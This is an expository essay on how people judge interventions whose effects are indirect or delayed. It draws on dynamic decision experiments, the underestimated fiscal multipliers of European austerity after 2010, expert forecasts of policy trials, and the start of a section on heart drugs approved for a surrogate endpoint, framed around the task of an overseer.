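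Differences in design may explain these results. Diehl delayed only the side effect on sales and told participants how long the delay was. Production still changed the inventory at once. Özgün and Barlas delayed the main effect and did not tell players by how much. The feedback in their game also weakened as the inventory approached its target, so students who reached the target quickly barely encountered the feedback. Delay may do most harm when people cannot tell whether their action is working and do not know how long to wait. Neither study tests this explanation directly, and both are small.

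### Practice, and the charge that the tasks are unfamiliar

Many participants in these experiments played an unfamiliar game once, and critics have argued that this exaggerates the errors. Tabacaru, Kopainsky and colleagues (2009), in *How can we assess whether our simulation models improve the system understanding*, cite a critique that players of the beer game did badly simply because they had too little practice.

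Practice does improve scores. Paich and Sterman's students played five times, with complete and immediate results after every decision, and their average profit rose from 13% of the naive rule's to 63%. If they had come to understand the feedback loops, practice should have helped them more where those loops were strong, but it did not. Their decisions suggest that they had learned roughly how large the market would eventually become. With each game they relied more on that figure and less on current demand. This worked because the potential market was the same size every time, and a manager launching a different product could not count on that.

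Özgün and Barlas tested whether practice carries over by having all the students play the same simple game at the start and end of a session. Students who played games with feedback or nonlinear responses in between did better at the simple game the second time. Those who played games with delays in between did not, even though they had improved at those games.

Familiarity with the subject seems to help less than one might expect. Most of the people who overinvested in fishing fleets in Moxnes's simulation came from the fisheries sector. Tabacaru and colleagues report that the reindeer task has given consistent results with students and experienced professionals, and that performance stayed practically the same when the task was set in another context. These results weaken the objection that participants did badly because the task was unfamiliar, but they do not refute it. Even long experience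 of fishing does not give someone the same amount of practice at setting the capacity of a whole fleet, and real managers can consult colleagues and look at neighbouring fisheries.

Sterman accepts part of the criticism. He compares his participants to teenagers who drink too much because they do not allow for the time alcohol takes to work. Most people learn from the quick and obvious consequences of drinking, but a firm may wait years for the results of an investment, and the manager who ordered it has often left by then. On this view, the first attempt in the laboratory is a fair model of decisions that people rarely get to repeat, including many of the slow interventions an overseer has to judge.

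### Displays, explanations and forecasts

Changing how people see their results has mixed effects. In *The effects of feedback format on dynamic decision making*, Atkins, Wood and Rutgers (2002) gave participants in an inventory game either graphs or tables. Those with graphs performed better, but those with tables showed more signs of learning. Participants' written reasons showed that they knew about the complicating factors but could not cope with them in either format.

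Explaining the causal structure has a similar weakness. In the quota experiment, some of Moxnes's participants received a description of how lichen growth and grazing work together, and it had no significant effect. Others received exact figures for how fast lichen regrows at each level, and their average income rose from 15% to 43% of the maximum. Even then, they seemed to use the figures to adjust a quota they already had in mind rather than work out a new policy. *Beyond Misperception*, by Schaffernicht, López-Astorga and colleagues, distinguishes having the wrong picture of a system from having the right picture but failing to think through the possibilities it implies. This distinction may explain the results, because a causal diagram addresses only the first problem.

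Trying out decisions in a simulator before the real attempt looks more promising. Tabacaru and colleagues report that people did better at the reindeer task when the instructions included simulations, but caution that this may only have given participants an extra attempt, in which they could find a good strategy by chance. Asking participants to explain their decisions would not settle whether this happened, because Tabacaru and colleagues also cite experiments in which the people who controlled a system best were worse at answering questions about it. An overseer's fluent explanation of a decision is therefore weak evidence that the decision is good.

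Brekke and Moxnes (2000), in *Do Numerical Simulation and Optimization Results Improve Management?*, tested forecasts and recommendations directly. They paid 64 students according to how well they managed simulated cod and capelin in the Barents Sea over 25 simulated years. Some students saw a four-year forecast for each species under a low and a high catch, others saw a recommendation for how many fish to leave in the sea, and a third group saw both. The students knew that the forecasts left out the effect of cod eating capelin and that the recommendations left out unemployment, which counted in the score.

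Both aids significantly improved results, and in an earlier version of the study, *Do models improve fishery management?* (1998), Brekke and Moxnes report that each aid worked better when combined with the other. The recommendations were useful even though a rough rule that Brekke and Moxnes worked out by hand beat them by 30% on average. Students without recommended targets tended to aim for past stock levels, which may partly explain why the recommendations helped. Students also badly misjudged how much the aids were worth, so an overseer's opinion of a forecasting tool is a poor guide to whether to keep it.

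### Whether people follow correct advice

The students in the fishery experiment received no competing advice, and Brekke and Moxnes note that this may have exaggerated the benefit. In *Are advice adhered to?*, Moxnes (2009) gave 134 people the reindeer pasture described above and conflicting statements from two "experts". One recommended keeping 1,800 animals for the first few years and then seeing what happened, which would have destroyed the pasture. The other recommended the best policy, which was to remove the whole herd for a year and then rebuild it. Moxnes did not tell participants which expert was right. They therefore had to judge a correct proposal in advance, much as an overseer does, though they could choose any herd size instead of answering yes or no.

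The correct expert argued in one of two ways. In what Moxnes calls the "activist" version, the expert blamed the previous owner's greed and pointed to overuse of natural resources around the world, but gave no evidence about this pasture. In the "systems analyst" version, the expert reasoned that the lichen had shrunk every year, so the herd must have been eating more than grew back, and that grazing had to fall below growth for a while before the lichen could recover. The comparison group was 33 students who had done the task without advice in earlier years.

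| | No advice | Correct advice from "activist" | Correct advice from "systems analyst" | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average herd in first year | 1,701 | 1,240 | 1,450 | 0 |
| Average lichen after ten years (mm) | 12 | 25 | 19 | 30 |

Advice improved the results even though one adviser gave bad advice, but only 8% of those who received advice removed the whole herd. The share who chose between 1 and 1,400 animals rose from 6% to about 35%, with some tendency to cluster around 900, halfway between the two recommendations. Moxnes estimates that 56% were unaffected by the advice. He inferred this by comparing the spread of decisions with and without advice, so the figure does not identify particular people who read the correct proposal and rejected it.

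Participants could have checked the correct proposal using the record they had been given and the same addition and subtraction as in the table of lichen growth above. Based on his earlier experiments, Moxnes expected very few people, if any, to do this. Those with the static picture would have seen removing the herd as disastrous and keeping it as safe.

Overall, the "activist" led to significantly smaller first-year herds and thicker lichen than the "systems analyst", despite making the weaker argument. Both versions of the expert recommended the same, correct action, so the difference came from how they argued for it. Moxnes suggests that blaming the previous owner may have appealed to people playing the new owner, but might provoke resistance in managers responsible for the earlier policy.

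Receiving 9 to 15 hours of teaching on stocks and flows before the experiment helped one group use the better argument. Given the "systems analyst" argument, they chose an average first-year herd of 1,294, compared with 1,582 for similar students at the start of the same course and 1,635 for military personnel on a logistics course. Only the difference from the military group was statistically significant. The trained group still did no better with this argument than with the "activist" argument, which led them to choose an average of 1,166.

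Choosing the midpoint between the experts' recommendations was a better response than it looks. A herd of 900 is below the 1,206 that the pasture can feed at the start, so the lichen recovers. On the growth curve above, keeping 900 animals for four years and 1,162 in the fifth brings the lichen to 30 mm, and the total number of animals kept over the five years is only about 1% lower than under the best policy. But this result depends on the two recommendations. If the correct expert had proposed 1,000 animals, the midpoint would have been 1,400 and the lichen would have kept shrinking.

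Later results did little to bring participants back to the correct advice. Those who started with 1,700 animals or more watched the lichen decline year after year, as the "systems analyst" would have predicted. Participants who had received the correct advice reduced their herds slightly faster than the others, but Moxnes thinks the difference is probably not statistically significant. The same share of participants had no lichen left after ten years with advice as without it.

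## Budget cuts in Europe after 2010

The students in Brekke and Moxnes's fishery experiment managed better with a forecast than without one, even though they knew what it left out. European governments also relied on forecasts when they planned spending cuts and tax rises around 2010. Those forecasts allowed for the damage that cuts do to an economy but underestimated it.

The 2008 financial crisis left many governments with large deficits. Under EU rules, a country whose deficit exceeds 3% of its yearly output receives a recommendation on how much to cut and by when. The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts the recommendation using its own growth forecasts. The member states' finance ministers, meeting as the Council, then approve or change it. Górnicka, Kamps and colleagues (2018), in *Learning about fiscal multipliers during the European sovereign debt crisis*, count 48 such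 recommendations to 24 countries between 2009 and 2015.

The direct effect of a cut is easy to predict, because the government spends less or taxes more, but the indirect effect is harder to predict. Households and firms lose income and spend less, so output falls, and tax revenue falls with it.

### The fiscal multiplier

Economists measure this effect with the fiscal multiplier, the change in output per unit of change in the budget. Pre-crisis studies of rich countries estimated it at roughly 0.5, meaning that a cut worth 1% of output lowered output by about half a percent.

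The multiplier can be larger in a slump. Normally the central bank lowers interest rates when the government cuts spending, which encourages people to borrow and spend. By 2010 rates in much of Europe were already close to zero, so central banks had little room to lower them. Households and firms that cannot borrow also have to spend less as soon as their income drops. And when many countries cut together, each sells less to the others, so exports cannot make up for weak demand at home.

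Economists had made these arguments by 2010, but some policymakers expected the opposite. Jean-Claude Trichet, president of the European Central Bank, said that year that cuts would help the recovery by restoring confidence. In April 2010 the economist Alberto Alesina presented research to the EU's finance ministers suggesting that spending cuts could even raise output. The European Commission's *European Economic Forecast Autumn 2010* has a chapter on how the cuts would affect the economy. Officials therefore knew about the indirect effect but misjudged its size, as happened with the rabbits on Macquarie Island.

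### What the multiplier does to debt

Governments made the cuts largely to reduce the ratio of debt to output. Suppose a country would end the year with an output of 100 and a debt of 100 without any cut, but its government makes a cut worth 3. Suppose also that each unit of lost output costs the budget 0.5, through lower tax revenue and higher unemployment benefits.

| | Multiplier 0.5 | Multiplier 1.5 |
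|---|---|---|
| Output | 98.5 | 95.5 |
| Direct saving | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Cost of lost output to the budget | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| Net saving | 2.25 | 0.75 |
| Debt | 97.75 | 99.25 |
| Ratio of debt to output | 99.2% | 103.9% |

With the larger multiplier, the government owes less money than it would have without the cut, but its debt ratio is higher. The European Commission's *Debt reduction and fiscal multipliers* (2012) describes a public debate about whether austerity could be "self-defeating" in this way. If debt is *d* times output, a cut raises the ratio in the first year when the multiplier exceeds 1/(*d* + 0.5). The threshold is 0.67 when debt equals output and 0.91 when debt is 60% of output.

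The first year's result can also mislead. If the cut is permanent but output recovers fully in the second year, the government saves the whole 3 that year and the debt ratio drops to 96.3%, even with a multiplier of 1.5. If output never recovers, the ratio takes six years to return to 100%. An overseer therefore needs to predict both how large the loss of output will be and how long it will last.

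### Blanchard and Leigh's test

In *Growth Forecast Errors and Fiscal Multipliers* (2013), Olivier Blanchard, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), and Daniel Leigh, of its research department, looked for the mistake by comparing countries. They reasoned that if forecasters had used too low a multiplier, growth should fall further short of forecasts in countries that planned larger cuts, whereas with the right multiplier those countries should do no worse against their forecasts than countries that planned small ones.

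"Growth Forecast Errors and Fiscal Multipliers" compared the IMF's April 2010 growth forecasts for 26 European economies with actual growth over 2010–11. It regressed the forecast error (actual minus forecast growth) on the size of the planned cut, measured as the forecast change in the budget balance after removing one-off items and the effects of the business cycle. The coefficient was −1.1, with a standard error of 0.26, so for every additional 1% of output in planned cuts, output ended up about 1% lower relative to forecast. Where planned cuts were larger, investment and consumption also fell further below forecast, and unemployment rose further above it.

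Checking the average accuracy of the growth forecasts would not have revealed that they were wrong about the effect of the cuts. Across the 26 countries, growth over the two years was only 0.2 percentage points higher than forecast, although governments had cut by about 0.9% of output more than the IMF expected. Other developments evidently raised growth and hid the mistake.

The coefficient stayed between −0.9 and −1.2 when Blanchard and Leigh controlled, one at a time, for twelve other variables known in 2010, including government debt, banking crises and household debt. It was −0.81 when they excluded the five countries that had IMF rescue programmes.

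Forecasters do not normally enter a multiplier into their models. It comes out of the model and depends on the kind of cut, so Blanchard and Leigh had to guess that forecasters had assumed about 0.5. Adding the missing 1.1 gives an actual multiplier of about 1.6, but this is an average and may not fit any particular country. Blanchard and Leigh also denied that their results made cuts undesirable, because a government has to weigh more than the short-term effect on output.

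### The objections

An early version appeared in October 2012 as a box in the IMF's *World Economic Outlook*. The Commission and the ECB responded with boxes of their own. The Irish Fiscal Advisory Council's *Battle of the Multiplier Boxes* (2013) summarises the exchange. The Commission also stressed the difference between permanent and temporary cuts, according to Bruegel's *Blogs review* (2012).

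The Commission's more direct challenge concerned sovereign risk, the danger that a government will not repay its debts. The Commission found that the link between planned cuts and disappointing growth no longer held after controlling for the rise in government bond yields. Investors' fears may have raised borrowing costs and depressed growth in the countries that were also cutting most. Blanchard and Leigh replied that slow growth can itself raise yields, so this control may remove part of the effect of the cuts. When they controlled instead for the cost of insuring against default in early 2010, the coefficient on planned cuts was −0.99. Even when they controlled for the later rise in that cost, it was −0.84. These checks deal well with the risks that forecasters could see at the time. They cannot rule out that investors later lost confidence in the same countries for other reasons, because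 the cuts were not assigned at random, unlike the policies in the trials whose results experts have tried to forecast.

Other critics questioned the choice of countries. CPB's *Update Blanchard and Leigh estimates* reports that the OECD suggested the result depended on including Greece. Without Greece and Germany, the two countries with the largest policy changes, the coefficient shrinks to −0.78 but remains significant. Across all 36 advanced economies, it is −0.54 and not significant. Blanchard and Leigh attribute this to a few extreme cases, such as New Zealand, which had an earthquake after the forecast. With a method that gives such cases less weight, they get −0.96. They find no effect in 14 emerging economies. Their explanation predicts this, since few of those economies had run out of room to lower interest rates.

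The choice of period matters more. The coefficient is −0.70 for forecasts made in 2009, −0.47 (not significant) for 2011, and −0.36 for 2012. Górnicka and colleagues, using the Commission's forecasts, found a large underestimate only in the spring 2010 forecasts. The autumn 2009 forecasts for the same two years give a coefficient of about −0.3, which is not significant. That weakens the case for a large and lasting error, although many governments announced their big programmes only in early 2010, so the autumn forecasts contained less information about the cuts.

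### What the Commission had assumed

Górnicka and colleagues replaced Blanchard and Leigh's guess of 0.5 for the multiplier with an estimate. The Commission publishes a forecast that assumes no new cuts, and its recommendations describe a path that includes them. Dividing the difference in output by the difference in cuts gives the multiplier the Commission must have used. For France in May 2013, for example, an extra cut of 1.6% of output was paired with an output loss of 0.9%, a multiplier of about 0.6.

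The average was about 0.26 in the Commission's proposals of 2009–11 and close to zero in recommendations issued in the first half of 2010. It rose to 0.66 in 2012–15. The early figures are less certain because recommendations before November 2011 gave only the average yearly cut and a deadline, so Górnicka and colleagues had to reconstruct the rest.

The deadlines themselves may have encouraged low assumptions about the multiplier, the output lost for each unit of budget cuts. If the budget loses half the value of any lost output, reducing the deficit by 1% of output takes cuts of 1% of output with a multiplier of zero, 1.33% with a multiplier of 0.5, and 2% with a multiplier of 1. Under realistic multipliers, governments would have needed either implausibly large cuts or later deadlines, at a time when ministers wanted to reassure investors.

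The Council sometimes made the problem worse. In late 2009 it approved yearly cuts for France and Spain that were a quarter of a percentage point smaller than the Commission had proposed, but it kept the deadlines and still relied on the result forecast for the larger cuts. The implied multiplier fell from 0.1 to −0.4 for France and from 0 to −0.5 for Spain, so the amended plans could work only if the cuts made output grow.

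### How large the multiplier really was

Gros, Liscai and Shamsfakhr (2022), in *Planned Fiscal Consolidation and Under-Estimated Multipliers*, object that Blanchard and Leigh used planned cuts and ignored what governments actually did. If *m* is the true multiplier and *m̂* the assumed one, then, leaving aside mistakes about underlying growth,

growth error = (*m̂* − *m*) × planned cut − *m* × (actual cut − planned cut) + other shocks.

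Blanchard and Leigh's main regression includes planned cuts but leaves out the gap between planned and actual cuts. This biases the result if countries with larger plans also tend to miss them by more. The omission hardly matters for 2010–11, because actual cuts in the IMF data exceeded plans by about the same amount whatever the size of the plan. Adding the gap to the regression changes the coefficient on planned cuts only from −1.10 to −1.08. The omission matters more for the forecasts of 2009, when planned cuts in the euro area had almost no relation to actual ones.

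The second term also gives a separate estimate of *m*. Using Commission forecasts for the EU in 2010–11, Gros and colleagues get 0.77, while the gap between assumed and actual multipliers is still 1.18. Blanchard and Leigh had warned against this method because governments change their plans in response to the economy, so a departure from plan may be a result of poor growth as well as a cause of it.

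| Estimate for 2010–11 | Underestimate | Assumed multiplier | Actual multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blanchard and Leigh, IMF forecasts | 1.1 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Blanchard and Leigh, Commission forecasts | 0.84 | 0.5 | 1.34 |
| Górnicka and colleagues | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.9 |
| Gros and colleagues, EU | 1.18 | −0.41 | 0.77 |

Górnicka and colleagues' estimate uses the cuts the Council recommended, which were closer to what governments did than the Commission's baseline forecast was. It also excludes Greece, Latvia, Lithuania and Denmark, which had unusual results. When they are included, the underestimate is only 0.1 and not significant, so this estimate is fragile too.

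Gros and colleagues conclude that the data do not support the claim that austerity did large, unanticipated damage. Yet their own figures show that forecasters underestimated the multiplier by as much as Blanchard and Leigh found. The two groups disagree mostly about what multiplier the forecasters initially assumed, and this affects the decision. In the example above, all four estimates imply that a cut raises the debt ratio in the first year if debt equals output. If debt is 60% of output, the two higher estimates imply a rise and the two lower ones a fall.

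### Whether the forecasts improved

The Commission raised its assumed multipliers within about three years, which was quick for an effect this hard to observe. But NIESR, a British economic research institute, quotes a letter in which Olli Rehn, the commissioner responsible for economic affairs, told finance ministers that the debate about multipliers "has not been helpful" and risked eroding confidence.

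Forecasters may then have overcorrected. In *Fiscal policy and growth forecasts in the EU*, Cronin and McQuinn (2021) repeated the test on one-year-ahead forecasts for 26 EU countries in 2013–18. The coefficient was now positive, about 0.6 for both the governments' and the Commission's forecasts, which means that cuts reduced growth less than forecast. Subtracting 0.6 from the Commission's multiplier of two-thirds would leave a multiplier near zero, which seems too low, so something else probably contributed. After controlling for the previous year's growth, the coefficient for the Commission's forecasts drops to 0.33 and is no longer significant at the 5% level. Gros and colleagues tested each year separately and found a discrepancy in the Commission's forecasts only for 2009–12.

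The *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) from the OBR, Britain's budget watchdog, compares what happened in 2024–25 with forecasts made one, two and five years earlier. Such a comparison can fail to reveal a wrong fiscal multiplier, as it would have in 2010–11.

### One error in many forecasts

A finance minister who distrusted the IMF's forecast in 2010 would probably have found a similar mistake in another forecaster's. For the 17 countries that four forecasters all covered, Blanchard and Leigh's coefficient is −1.13 for the IMF, −0.90 for the Commission, −0.77 for the Economist Intelligence Unit, a private firm, and −0.53 for the OECD. Because the forecasters made similar mistakes, their agreement was weak evidence that they were right. Adding judges with similar biases to a panel does little good for the same reason. Cronin and McQuinn suggest that international bodies depend on national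 governments for information and may absorb their biases, which would help explain the similarity.

The OECD's smaller error shows that the mistake was partly avoidable. In December 2010 the OECD published figures suggesting a multiplier close to 1 for a balanced package of spending cuts and tax rises. Its forecasters may have done better because they were already using such figures in the spring.

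The forecasts also made it possible to find the mistake, because they included figures for how much each country would cut and how much its economy would grow. Blanchard and Leigh could therefore test them two years later without access to the models. The mistake showed up clearly because it was common to 26 countries, whereas separate mistakes in different directions would have largely cancelled out.

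Outsiders could check the multiplier only indirectly. *Revising the multipliers and revising the forecasts*, by the French research institute OFCE, tried to estimate it from changes in the forecasts for 2012. If changes in planned cuts explained all the revisions, the multiplier would have been 2.5 for the IMF and 4.3 for the OECD, which OFCE considered too high to fit the IMF's own analysis. Since November 2011, the Commission's recommendations have included a full scenario from which ministers can calculate the multiplier before they vote. Górnicka and colleagues want the Commission, the IMF and the OECD to also publish the multipliers behind their regular forecasts.

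## Experts' forecasts of policy trials

In a randomised trial, unlike in the European budget cuts, researchers choose at random who receives the intervention, so the later difference between those who received it and those who didn't estimates its treatment effect. Researchers who collect predictions before they see the results can score them against this estimate. An overseer has to make the same kind of prediction about what an intervention will change.

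Experts who forecast the results of policy trials usually express effects in standard deviations (SD) of the outcome, which lets them compare effects on test scores with effects on incomes, for example. An effect of 0.2 SD would move someone from the middle of the untreated group to about its 58th percentile.

In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) analysed the first 100 projects on the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website they help run where researchers ask for predictions of their findings. The projects attracted 53,298 forecasts between 2020 and 2024, and 66 of the projects had results to compare with the forecasts. The platform's *Newsletters* report more than 4,700 forecasters. Not all the projects are policy trials, and the newsletters also list a survey about statistical tests in economics journals.

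Forecasters overestimated treatment effects on average, but their average forecast predicted the actual effect quite well. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people. Expertise in the field of the study made no difference, but people who did well on one study tended to do well on others.

More confident forecasters were less accurate. Vivalt (2025) notes that most earlier research found otherwise, and attributes the result to particular overconfident forecasters. An overseer's stated confidence in a proposal may therefore depend more on the overseer than on the proposal.

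Some of the optimism may come from how researchers ask for forecasts. *Forecasting the Results of Experiments* randomly varied the question format for three development economics studies, and people gave higher forecasts when the slider covered a wider range.

### How measures of accuracy disagree

A forecaster can be too optimistic and still be useful. Suppose that four programmes have true effects of −0.05, 0.02, 0.08 and 0.15 SD, and that a programme is worth its cost if its effect exceeds 0.04, so an overseer should approve only the last two. The table compares three invented forecasters. The "optimist" adds 0.15 to every true effect, the "averager" always predicts the true average of 0.05, and the "swapper" switches the predictions for the programmes with effects of 0.02 and 0.15 but gets the other two exactly right.

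| | Optimist | Averager | Swapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average absolute error (SD) | 0.15 | 0.065 | 0.065 |
| Correlation with true effects | 1.00 | none | 0.22 |
| Correct signs | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Correct approvals and rejections | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| The same, after subtracting the forecaster's average error | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

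The optimist has the largest errors, but an overseer who knows about the bias can subtract it and decide every case correctly. Absolute error measures how useful forecasts are when taken at face value, while correlation measures how useful they are to someone with enough past results to correct for bias. DellaVigna and Vivalt recommend shrinking forecasts and giving more weight to accurate forecasters, which also requires past results.

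Forecasters can also correctly predict the outcome under one condition but get the direction of the treatment effect wrong. *Predicting Social Science Results* (Evans, Imai and Toussaert, 2025) gives the example of an experiment in which researchers gave people "lost" wallets containing different amounts of money. Economists predicted that people would return 69% of the wallets with no money and 66% of those with $94. The actual figures were 39% and 66%. The economists expected the money to reduce returns by 3 percentage points, but it increased them by 27.

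Evans and colleagues also gathered 104 papers containing forecasts of more than 3,000 outcomes. They took pairs of policies tested on the same outcome and checked how often forecasters correctly predicted which policy had the larger effect. They tried six ways of combining the forecasts, including the average and the share of forecasters who favoured each policy, and only some of them beat random guessing. An overseer choosing between two proposals needs to be able to tell which will have the larger effect, and a low average forecast error doesn't guarantee that ability.

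Measures of forecast error also differ in how much weight they give to large misses. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, compared an AI model's forecasts of 862 results with a simple benchmark, the average effect in the other papers. The model's median error was 35% smaller than the benchmark's, its mean error was 20% smaller and its mean squared error was 39% smaller. Part of the error comes from noise in the trials' own estimates. For the results that had standard errors, removing this noise reduced the model's mean squared error from 0.024 to 0.015.

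### A village programme in Sierra Leone

In 2005 the government of Sierra Leone, with World Bank support, launched a programme called GoBifo in a randomly chosen half of 236 villages. Each participating village received about $5,000, or $100 per household, and six months of help from programme staff. It had to form a development committee that included women and young men. The committee then chose and managed small projects, such as latrines or cement floors for drying crops.

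The programme's direct effect was to give villages new facilities. It was also supposed to indirectly affect how villages governed themselves, because people who had run one project together should find it easier to organise the next.

Casey, Glennerster and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Run Effects of Aid*, measured both effects in 2009 and again in 2016, 11 years after the launch. Before analysing the 2016 data, they asked 126 experts to predict the results on a scale from −0.5 to +0.5 standard deviations. The experts included policymakers and students in Sierra Leone, staff of international aid agencies, and academics and doctoral students abroad.

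| | Effect in 2009 (SD) | Effect in 2016 (SD) | Average forecast for 2016 (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilities and economic activity | 0.298 | 0.204 | 0.218 |
| Village institutions | 0.028 | 0.066 | 0.095 |

The effect on facilities was still present in 2016, when the participating villages had an average of 3.5 working facilities from a list of 12, compared with 2.5 in the other villages. The difference includes any effect of a smaller second phase, which gave 60 of the villages another $1,300 each.

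The experts' average forecast for facilities and economic activity was almost exactly right, but individual forecasts ranged from zero to 0.5. Their standard deviation was about 0.126, so an expert missed by roughly 0.1 on average. Copying the 2009 result would have given an error of 0.094. An overseer who consulted only one of these experts could therefore expect to be about as accurate as one who relied on the 2009 result.

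The groups disagreed most about the indirect effect. Policymakers and students in Sierra Leone predicted an effect on institutions of about 0.25, nearly four times the actual effect. Policymakers and students in richer countries were about right on average. Academics were more pessimistic, and 11 of the 23 predicted exactly zero. Only 39% of the policymakers invited from richer countries completed the survey, so those who did may not be typical.

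The Sierra Leonean policymakers therefore overestimated the indirect effect despite their local knowledge. Casey and colleagues point out in an earlier version of the paper, *Long Run Effects of Aid* (2021), that the consequences depend on why policymakers support such programmes. Someone who approved GoBifo for its facilities would have been right to expect lasting benefits, but anyone hoping to reform village government would have been disappointed.

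The researchers showed the 2009 results to a random subset of the experts, which brought their forecasts for institutions closer to the truth but made no significant difference to their forecasts for facilities. The earlier effect on institutions was close to zero, which gave the optimists a reason to lower their forecasts.

Even with 11 years of data, it is unclear whether the indirect effect grew or faded. The 2009 and 2016 surveys used partly different measures of institutions. On the measures they shared, the effect was 0.086 in 2009 and 0.065 in 2016.

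The experts made their largest error in predicting what share of villages would apply for the $2,500 grants that district councils were offering for local projects. They predicted 42%, but 98% applied, more than any expert had predicted. Unlike most of the conditions they forecast, this one had no earlier figure to start from.

### Forecasting further ahead

Researchers can seldom score old long-range forecasts. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* found that forecasts made ten or more years ahead were often too vague to judge. The economist David Rhys Bernard avoided both the vagueness and the wait by using trials that were already under way, a method he explains in his Manifund funding proposal, *I will pay 30 superforecasters to make forecasts of long-run treatment effects*. The only published results came from about two years after each trial began, and Bernard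 was about to receive results from years five to ten. A forecast of a year-ten result therefore extended about eight years beyond the published results, but he could score it within months.

Bernard and his co-authors collected 25,980 forecasts from 511 people about the early and later effects of seven trials. Academics and experienced forecasters were more accurate than lay people, but neither group consistently beat a set of simple benchmarks. The researchers also gave randomly chosen participants advice on forecasting, details of the intervention or information about the local setting, and found no evidence that any of these improved accuracy.

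The experienced forecasters beat the academics on Bernard's preferred measure, the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability density that a forecaster assigned to the actual result. But the two groups did not differ significantly on absolute error, which uses only the central estimate.

The experienced forecasters were no better at naming the most likely effect, but they were better at giving a realistic range, which can improve a forecast's score. Suppose two people both predict an effect of 0.10 SD, one with a standard error of 0.02 and the other with 0.10, and the result is 0.20. Their absolute errors are the same, but if their forecasts are normal distributions, the first scores −9.5 and the second 0.9, where higher is better. All the groups were overconfident. Bernard recruited fewer than the 30 experienced forecasters he wanted, so the comparison is based on a small group.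 A realistic range matters most to an overseer when an action has a small chance of doing serious harm.

Comparing errors on early and later results does not directly measure how much a longer horizon reduces accuracy, because the questions also change. If an effect fades to nothing, a cautious forecaster can make a smaller absolute error about year ten than about year two while knowing less about year ten. If trials lose track of participants, later results are noisier and every forecast looks worse. A fairer test would use the same outcome in the same trial and check whether the forecasters' errors grow faster than those of a simple benchmark. With seven trials, one unusual programme could still change the answer. The forecasters knew the field but did not consistently beat the benchmarks, which suggests that much of the difficulty lies in the questions themselves.

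Because uncertainty grows with time, an overseer should rely less on forecasts of more distant effects. Rethink Priorities' *Uncertainty over time and Bayesian updating* examines this with statistical predictions of trial effects from 1 to 20 years ahead. In an invented example, true effects average zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a forecast predicts 0.3. If forecast errors have the same standard deviation, the best estimate is half the forecast, or 0.15. If the errors for a more distant year have a standard deviation of 0.2, the best estimate is a fifth of the forecast, or 0.06. A large benefit forecast for the distant future can therefore be worth less than a modest one that will arrive soon.

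Statistical methods can err in the opposite direction from people. *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data* tests methods that use a trial's early results to predict its long-run effect, and finds that they tend to underestimate it. One possible reason is that they capture only the part of an effect that passes through the measured early outcomes. If a school programme raises adult income through both test scores and friendships, a prediction based only on test scores misses the income gained through friendships.

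### Whether warnings reduce optimism

Experts do not always lower their forecasts when they learn that an intervention has failed before. *Inaccurate forecasting of a randomized controlled trial* reports an experiment in which 280 academics and research staff in the United States and Pakistan predicted the results of a trial. In the trial, Pakistani provincial politicians sent voters recorded phone messages, asked them a question and sometimes followed up on the answers. This did not change voters' opinions of the politicians or the government, either in the trial or in a smaller pilot before it.

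The experts' average forecasts were often more than five times the actual effects, even though the most accurate forecasters could earn a payment. Hoping to make the forecasts more realistic, the researchers asked some experts to estimate first how many people would answer the phone and respond to the question, since an intervention can have little effect if hardly anyone takes part. This did not significantly change the forecasts. The experts also misjudged both response rates by about 25 percentage points, guessing too low for answering the phone and too high for answering the question.

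The researchers then told the experts that the pilot had found no effect and let them revise their forecasts. Only those who did not claim expertise in the subject revised them as expected. The subject experts may have assumed, reasonably but wrongly, that the team had fixed the programme before expanding it. An overseer could make the same assumption when an AI system resubmits a failed proposal with changes.

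The earlier results helped experts in Sierra Leone, at least with forecasts about institutions. Those experts saw a numerical estimate from the same villages, whereas the experts in the phone study learned about a pilot with one politician. Experts may find it harder to dismiss evidence from the same people and programme, but two studies are too few to establish this.

### Effects on people outside the trial

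Someone who forecasts trials perfectly may still be unable to forecast a policy's effect on a whole economy, because a trial usually misses effects on people outside it. Suppose a training scheme gets jobs for an extra 10 of every 100 trainees, but 6 of those jobs would otherwise have gone to other people. The economy gains 4 jobs. The trial would show a gain of 10 if those 6 people are outside it, and 16 if they are all in a comparison group of 100.

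Such effects matter little for some programmes. Casey and colleagues think few of GoBifo's benefits spread to the comparison villages, where the number of working facilities hardly changed, although they did not survey households in 2016. But for a budget cut, the main effect to predict is other people's loss of income.

People and firms also adapt to a policy over time. *Long-term Causal Effects in Policy Analysis* gives the example of a higher minimum wage, for which researchers may have only a year of employment data. Employers and workers may still be responding to the change and to each other's decisions at that point, so the effect after a year can differ from the long-term effect.

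Trials may also be unusually easy to forecast because researchers describe them carefully. Vivalt found that forecasts tended to be more accurate for studies with longer descriptions, and noted that well-documented studies may be the easiest to predict. A trial plan specifies who will receive what and which outcome will count, while someone overseeing a national policy may have to work out which outcomes to consider before predicting any.

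## Heart drugs approved for suppressing irregular beats

In the 1980s, American doctors prescribed two heart drugs, encainide and flecainide, to about 200,000 people before any trial had tested whether the drugs prolonged life. The doctors relied on heart rhythm as a surrogate endpoint, a quick measurement used in place of the outcome that matters, in this case survival. User ratings of an AI assistant are a similar substitute for measuring how much it benefits the user.

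### What doctors and regulators knew

Many people who survive a heart attack have extra beats that start too early in the heart's lower chambers. In studies at the time, frequent extra beats were associated with about four times the death rate. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed these beats very effectively. NIH's *Be Skeptical About Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints* (2018), by the cardiologist Mike Lauer, describes how doctors reasoned that since the beats signaled a risk of sudden death and the drugs removed the beats, the drugs should prevent sudden death.

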